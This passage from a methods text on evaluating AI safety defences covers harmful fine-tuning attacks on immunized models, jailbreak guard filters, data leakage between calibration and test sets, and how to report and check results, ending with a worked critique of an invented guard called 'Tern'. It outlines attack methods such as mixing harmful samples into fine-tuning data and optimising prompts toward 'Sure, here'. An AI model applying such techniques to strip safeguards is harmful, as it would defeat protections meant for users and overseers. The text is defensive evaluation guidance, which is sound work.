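The separate BeaverTails sets built for BECON, described earlier, include 4,986 attack samples and 699 test questions. In one group of experiments, a company fine-tunes a model on data its customers submit. The attacker submits 1,000 samples, some harmful and the rest from a harmless task, and the company trains the model on all of them.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compares two attacks that each mix 100 harmful samples into the fine-tuning data. One uses unseen BeaverTails samples, and the other uses samples from PureBad-100, a separate harmful dataset. The table gives the share of test questions that Llama-2-7B answered harmfully after each attack.

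| Source of harmful samples | Harmless task | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, unseen | School mathematics | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| PureBad-100 | School mathematics | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| PureBad-100 | Film reviews | 15.8% | 2.7% |
| PureBad-100 | News topics | 14.5% | 3.0% |

When the customer's data contained only mathematics, the two models gave harmful answers to 2.1% and 1.9% of the questions. BECON therefore stopped nearly all the damage from either source. The defended model's score was 0.3 points higher with PureBad-100 than with BeaverTails, but the undefended model's score was 4.3 points lower. PureBad-100 was therefore the weaker attack, which the defended scores alone would not show.

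The change of source was also fairly small. PureBad-100 has only 100 samples, and it may be close to BeaverTails in content, since both pair harmful requests with compliant answers. Only the attack samples came from PureBad-100. The test questions still came from BeaverTails, so the test could miss an attack that taught the model to answer requests like those in PureBad-100 but still refuse BeaverTails questions. Adding test questions from PureBad-100 would let the test detect such an attack.

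The test with PureBad-100 also assumes that the company controls the training. An attacker who has the weights can train on harmful samples alone for as long as they like. In such experiments with unseen BeaverTails samples, the share of harmful answers with BECON was 1.0% after 5 passes through the attack data, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. The paper reports no such experiment with a second source, and says protection may weaken if the attacker's harms differ substantially from those in the defence samples.

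### Replacing the data in image models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that protection often weakened when the attack differed from the one the defender had trained against. In one experiment on defended image generators, they used imitation of a particular artist as a stand-in for the harmful capability and changed only the images the attacker trained on.

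Protection here is the percentage of the undefended model's success that the defence removes. If, after fine-tuning, the undefended model's pictures score 0.80 for similarity to the artist's work and the defended model's pictures score 0.60, the protection is 25%. The table gives the results for two defences, IMMA and CLAMP.

| Artist | IMMA, defender's images | IMMA, other images | CLAMP, defender's images | CLAMP, other images |
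|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 17.6% | 15.5% | 18.4% | 12.8% |
| Tyler Edlin | 18.6% | 17.1% | 40.1% | 32.4% |
| Kilian Eng | 21.8% | 10.3% | 21.5% | 11.3% |
| Thomas Kinkade | 18.4% | 11.4% | 30.5% | 20.0% |
| Kelly McKernan | 23.6% | 12.2% | 37.2% | 29.9% |

Protection fell in all ten cases, from an average of 20.0% to 13.3% for IMMA and from 29.5% to 21.3% for CLAMP. The falls for Van Gogh and Tyler Edlin with IMMA are small enough to be due to chance. About two thirds of the protection remained on average, so these defences depended only partly on the defender's images. The substitute images were synthetic, and a real attacker's images might have a larger or smaller effect.

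Another experiment, which changed only the defender's data, tested CondNum, a defence meant to stop an image classifier from learning a chosen task. When defender and attacker trained on the same real photographs, protection was 21.0% for recognizing car models, 35.6% for a second vehicle dataset and 5.6% for flowers. When the defender had to use synthetic images instead, protection fell to 6.7%, 6.5% and −5.0%. The negative figure means the defended model learned to recognize flowers better than the undefended one.

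This test resembles the position of a defender who knows what to prevent but has no real examples of it. However, switching to synthetic images removed the shared photographs and the shared source at the same time, and synthetic images may also be worse training material. Defending with half of the real photographs and attacking with the other half would show how much protection had come from using the same photographs for both.

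For language models, Li and colleagues split one benchmark of harmful requests into 596 defence examples, 238 attack examples and 358 test examples. After an ordinary attack, three models defended with CLAMP gave harmful answers to between 0.6% and 4.8% of the test requests. This result covers only unseen samples from the same source, because they did not substitute text from a second one. The evidence on changing sources in language models therefore comes mainly from RepNoise, which failed, and BECON, which passed a fairly easy test.

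### The order of tests

A developer can learn what her defence depends on by attacking it with four sets of samples, each less like her calibration data than the last.

| Attack samples | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The defence samples themselves | The defence can block learning from the data it was built on | Whether it works on any other data |
| Unseen samples from the same categories | It doesn't depend on those particular samples | Whether it covers other kinds of harm |
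| A withheld category of the same collection | It extends to a kind of harm the developer left out | Whether it depends on the collection's authors, format or style |
| A different source | It can stop an attacker whose data resemble that source | Whether it stops attacks with less similar data or more training |

Passing the test with unseen samples supports only one of the four claims set out earlier, the one about new examples of known attacks. Supporting the claim about unseen families or sources requires the last two tests.

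If the developer withholds one category from the start, she can run all four tests on the same defended model. She should also attack an undefended model, using the same number of attack samples and the same training settings throughout. With three random seeds, running the four tests on both models takes 24 fine-tuning runs. Li and colleagues similarly recommend stating which parts of the attack stay fixed and changing one part at a time before combining changes.

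Suppose the undefended model gives harmful answers to 70% of the test questions after every attack, and the defended model to 4%, 7%, 12% and 35%, in the order of the table. Sharing samples lowers the defended model's rate of harmful answers by 3 points. The new category raises it by 5 points, and the new source by 23 more. A developer who stopped at the withheld category would report 12% and miss the largest weakness. If the undefended model's rate changes between tests, she should compare the share of harmful answers that the defence prevents in each test.

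The contrast between HEx-PHI and PureBad-100 suggests that the result for a different source depends heavily on which source she picks, although those tests involved different defences. She should therefore use several sources, choose them before running any attacks, and report each result separately. For each source, she should state how many samples it has, what kinds of harm it covers and whether any of it comes from the collection she used for the defence.

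## Reporting the separation and checking a published report

A developer who has kept her data apart still has to show it, because readers see only her scores and her description of the test. She should report eight things:

1. Every part of the defence that she set on data, including thresholds, guard prompts, stored examples and any ready-made model inside it.
2. The source, size and date of each pool of data.
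3. The unit by which she split the data, such as prompt, behaviour, attack family or source.
4. How she searched for overlap, which cut-off she used and how much she found, even if she found none.
5. What she froze, and when.
6. How many versions she compared, and on which data.
7. How many times she scored the evaluation sets, with the result each time.
8. The results with and without the overlapping items.

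For an invented filter, all of this fits into one paragraph:

> We used data to set two parts of the filter: a threshold, and the weights of a probe that reads an open-weight model's activations. We trained 12 versions of the probe on 6,000 attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts from datasets A and B, both released in 2024, and kept the version with the highest AUC on 2,000 other prompts from A and B. We set the threshold at the fifth-largest score of 1,000 harmless prompts that users sent to our service in January 2026. On 2 March 2026 we froze the filter, the metrics and the rules for discarding examples. We split by source, taking the 400 test attacks from dataset C, which appeared in April 2026 and has one prompt per behaviour. The 2,000 harmless test prompts come from our service in the same month. We removed known templates and compared every test prompt with all our calibration data by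 embedding similarity. At a cut-off of 0.85, which we chose by reading 150 pairs, 32 test attacks and no harmless test prompts had a near-duplicate. We could not search the open-weight model's own training data. We scored the test set twice because a bug cut off long prompts in the first run. The detection rate in that run was 71.0%. In the second run the filter caught 312 of 400 attacks (78.0%), or 282 of the 368 without near-duplicates (76.6%, 95% interval 72% to 81%). It flagged 11 of 2,000 harmless prompts (0.55%).

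Many authors would write only "we use a held-out test set", but a reader can't tell from that how separate the test attacks were. It would be true of this filter, and also of one whose developer kept the test attacks out of training but compared 50 versions on them or used them to pick the threshold. A developer could also write it after shuffling and splitting one dataset, with the same behaviours and jailbreak templates on both sides of the split.

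With the full paragraph, a reader can work out that the filter caught 30 of the 32 near-duplicates and that they added 1.4 points to the score. Anyone who distrusts the cut-off can repeat the search on datasets A, B and C. But the developer doesn't list the attack methods in each dataset, so her result supports a claim about a new source but not about new attack methods.

### What readers can verify

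In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) checked what 30 developers had published about overlap between their models' training data and public test sets. They accepted either open training data or an overlap figure for each test set with a clear description of the method. As of September 2024, only nine models met this standard. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google did not describe its method in enough detail.

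The standard is low, since Zhang and colleagues didn't judge the quality of the methods. GPT-4 met it, but they also cite GPT-4 as a warning. OpenAI had reported no contamination on a set of programming problems, and someone later found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems are a small sample, but the result shows why readers need to be able to check a developer's denial.

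Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) give readers much more to check in *SoK*, a systematization of research on prompt security. They tested nine defences on 11 models, using 20 attacks and 100 harmful requests. They released 166,200 model outputs with the settings and judges' decisions, so a reader can leave out any request and recalculate the scores.

The table compares this with disclosures described earlier.

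| Work | What the researchers disclose | What a reader can work out | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroArmor* | No identical rows across the splits, and no claim about similar meaning | Exact copies did not raise the score | That reworded copies are rare |
| Lan and colleagues | The size and use of each split, and the freeze before scoring | Each fitted part had its own data | That nobody had scored the test examples before |
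| Oblakov and colleagues | Scores before and after removing overlapping prompts | How far those prompts moved the score | That the search found most of the overlap |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | The attack set is secret | Developers could not easily tune on it | That the attacks are valid and varied |
| Hong and colleagues | Outputs, settings and judgements for each request | The score on any subset, or with another judge | That nobody set the defences on similar requests |

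The last entry matters because Hong and colleagues took most of their defences from other researchers. Their records include each defence's threshold, but a reader can't tell from the threshold which examples were used to choose it. For RPO, a defence that adds an optimised safety prompt, a reader would need to know which harmful requests its developers used to optimise the prompt.

Detailed settings can also reveal a flaw that the scores alone would not. One of the defences, a simple output filter, cut the average attack success rate on six hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7%. It also reduced their accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points because, according to an appendix, it replaces any answer that contains no refusal phrase. One of the three judges checks for the same phrases, so the filter succeeds on that judge almost by definition. Hong and colleagues avoid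 this problem by basing their main results on a different judge.

Offering to share data on request is a poor substitute for releasing it. *reforms* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had made that offer. For 1,669 of these papers, the authors did not provide the data.

### Choosing test requests by undefended success

Hong and colleagues selected their 100 requests in a step they call calibration. They drew 300 requests from three benchmarks and gave them to 29 models, without any attack or defence. They kept the 50 requests with the highest average success rate (89.3% as a group) and the 50 with the lowest (46.4%). They say that this step "uses no attack or defense outcomes" and only builds the dataset.

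The statement rules out choosing requests that make a particular defence look better, but the choice can still affect later scores. Hong and colleagues define a defence's gain as the attack success rate without it minus the rate with it. If a defence stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, its gain is about 45 points when the undefended rate is 89.3% and about 23 points when it is 46.4%. Gains on requests chosen this way are therefore hard to compare with gains on other requests. As with fine-tuning defences, it is better to compare the share of attacks that would otherwise succeed that each defence prevents.

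The distortion can be worse when a researcher uses one model's answers to select the requests and then reuses those answers as the undefended result. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each of 200 requests half the time, at random. The researcher runs it once and keeps the 100 or so requests that got harmful answers. The undefended attack success rate on those requests is 100% by construction. A new run with a defence that does nothing gives about 50%, so the defence seems to have prevented half of the attacks.

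Hong and colleagues largely avoid this, because they ranked the requests by an average over 29 models and measured undefended success separately for each model in the main experiment. The separate measurements were necessary because, without an attack, the six hosted models gave harmful answers to 10.3% of the chosen requests and the five open models to 36.0%, compared with about 68% in the calibration step. That step used more models and seven judges, which probably explains most of the difference.

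Hong and colleagues' selection also leaves out the middle 200 requests, so the final set doesn't represent the three benchmarks. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a similar problem in a study that tried to predict autism. The researchers had excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so the results were probably too optimistic. Hong and colleagues kept both extremes, so it is less clear whether their results are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

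### What existing standards cover

Kapoor and Narayanan count such sampling bias as one of eight types of leakage. They define leakage as a false relationship in the data that usually makes a model look better than it is. Four types come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preparing the two sets together, choosing input features using both, and leaving duplicates across the split. A fifth is using information that the model wouldn't have in practice, as when an evaluator gives a defence the plain request behind an encoded attack. The other three are testing on data older than the training data, dependence between training and test examples, and sampling bias.

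Shared behaviours and attack methods make the calibration and test data dependent. Kapoor and Narayanan don't count dependence as leakage if the claim is about data with the same dependence, which agrees with the rule that the separation required depends on the claim.

Researchers at Princeton University collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes a review of computer security research that found pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers.

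Leakage can change a paper's conclusion as well as its numbers. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the advantage almost disappeared. In one paper, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC.

To prevent such errors, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions. Authors must argue that their training and test data are separate, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data match the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that wrong answers may falsely reassure reviewers.

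REFORMS, the checklist by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, has 32 items and covers the whole research process. Both tools are for research that uses machine learning to answer scientific questions. Their designers excluded work that mainly develops new methods, as most papers on defences do, although Kapoor and colleagues think parts of the checklist could help with such work too.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks and defences directly, but is mostly about noise. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues also ran one attack on one model with several reasonable versions of the prompt format, character filter and number format, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A reader who sees a gap of a few points between two papers therefore can't assume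 that overlap between calibration and attack data caused it.

Beyer and colleagues discuss one kind of overlap that a search for matching prompts would miss. Many attacks optimise a prompt until the model starts its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". A defence trained to resist those phrases can stop attacks that aim for them and still fail against others. Beyer and colleagues give the example of the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, which remained vulnerable to PAIR. However, their closing recommendations contain nothing about keeping calibration and test data apart.

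Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. A developer could preregister her test set, metrics and number of versions, along with a digital fingerprint of the frozen filter so others can confirm she didn't change it. This makes it harder to revise the filter after a poor score. Preregistration doesn't prove that she had never run the filter on the test set before, and the planned calibration and test data may still overlap.

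| Guidance | What it covers on separation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy | Duplicates, dependence, dates, and steps that use test data | A separate type for choosing among versions on the test set |
| REFORMS | Sources and dates, splits, model selection, tuning, duplicates | The amount of overlap, the number of test runs, results without the overlap |
| Zhang, Klyman and colleagues | An overlap figure and method for each test set | Data that set thresholds or guided the choice of a version |
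| Carlini and colleagues' checklist | Testing with attacks other than those used in training | Separating calibration examples from test examples |
| Beyer and colleagues | Defences trained on the attacks' target phrases | A recommendation on data separation |
| Preregistration | What the researchers planned, and when | Whether the planned data overlap |

Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. The same is true of the eight items at the start of this section, which give a reader the facts needed to judge a result but don't guarantee that the result is good.

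### Judging a paper

Suppose a paper introduces a guard model called Tern. The authors split a jailbreak collection in half at random by prompt, fine-tuned Tern on one half, and tested it on the other, Set A. They trained five versions and kept the one that caught the most attacks in Set B, a public benchmark. Set C contains attacks that another team made with four methods absent from the training data. The authors set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless test prompts.

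| Test set | Inputs | Flagged by Tern | Flagged by an older guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 500 attacks | 96% | 83% |
| Set B | 200 attacks | 90% | 84% |
| Set C | 100 attacks | 72% | 70% |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The abstract claims that Tern catches 91.5% of attacks, "including unseen ones", and beats the older guard by 10 points. A reader can check these claims in six steps.

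1. List the parts that the authors set on data. They set the weights on the jailbreak collection, chose the version on Set B and set the threshold on the harmless test prompts.

2. Trace the sources. The documentation of Set B shows that 40 of its 200 attacks come from the collection on which the authors trained Tern. If a benchmark has rules against tuning on its test part, as HarmBench does, the reader should also check whether the authors followed them.

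3. Find the unit of splitting. The authors split Set A by prompt, so most of its attacks probably share a behaviour and a method with the training data. Set B comes from a different source, apart from those 40 attacks. Set C has new methods.

4. Ask which metrics the overlap could have moved. Training on related attacks could raise the detection rate on Sets A and B, and so could choosing the version on Set B. The 1.0% false positive rate only restates the target. The threshold flags 10 of the 1,000 prompts, so it lies at the eleventh-largest score. On new prompts from the same source, the rate would average 1.1%, with a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 1.7%.

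5. Bound the inflation. On Set B, the overlapping fraction is 20% and the reported rate is 90%. Even if Tern caught all 40 overlapping attacks, it caught 140 of the other 160, or 87.5%, so the overlap added at most 2.5 points. Picking the best of five equally good versions on 200 attacks adds another 2.5 points on average if their errors are independent, and about 1 point if they are strongly correlated. Together, the two problems could lower the 90% to about 85%. For Set A, this method gives no useful limit, because almost every attack may share something with the training data.

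6. Decide which claim survives. Tern catches about 96% of new prompts from a collection it was trained on, provided that few of them are near-duplicates, and roughly 85% to 90% of the attacks in a public benchmark. It catches 72% of attacks made with four new methods. The interval for that last figure is 62% to 81% if the attacks are independent, and wider if attacks by the same method tend to succeed together.

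The 91.5% describes none of these cases, and it is high mainly because 500 of the 800 attacks come from Set A. Tern's lead over the older guard is 13 points on Set A. On Set B it is 6 points, but it could shrink to about 1 if the older guard does equally well on the overlapping and clean attacks. On Set C it is two attacks out of 100. As with the civil-war papers, the evidence that the new model is better is weaker than the evidence that it works. Tern is better on attacks like those in the training data, but the paper gives no good evidence that it is better on others.

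### Finding overlap after publication

The 40 shared attacks may be discovered only after Tern is published. The quickest repair is to rescore the model without them, which requires only the stored result for each prompt. If Tern had caught 38 of the 40, it caught 142 of the remaining 160, and Tern can report 88.8% next to the original 90%. But removing attacks may change how hard the test is.

A better repair is to remove the overlap from the calibration data and run the test again. The authors replace the training prompts that match Set B with unrelated ones, retrain the model and score it on all 200 attacks, so the test's difficulty stays the same. They should use several random seeds, because retraining alone can change the result by a point or two. If the overlap affected only a threshold, they can choose a new one on clean data and apply it to the stored scores without retraining. If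 the split itself is the problem, they have to rebuild the datasets, as BECON did to avoid the overlap in earlier work.

Neither repair changes the fact that the authors used Set B to choose a version. Removing 40 attacks leaves 160 that they used to pick the winner, and retraining only the winner keeps their original choice. They could repeat the whole selection on other data and then score the new winner on Set B. However, they have already seen how the versions did on Set B, so a test on new attacks would be more convincing.

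Authors who can't rerun anything can narrow the claim. The Princeton list points out that a claim that fails to reproduce isn't necessarily wrong, since it may hold in fewer circumstances than its authors asserted. For Set A, the authors can keep the 96% and replace "unseen attacks" with "new prompts from the same collection", which may be the only correction the result needs.

Authors should correct the score as soon as they find the problem, because other researchers may already be relying on it. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes an oncology paper, published in *Nature* in 2020, that had over 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it. Authors should include the corrected score, the old score and the reason for the change in the abstract, the model's documentation and any leaderboard that lists the result.
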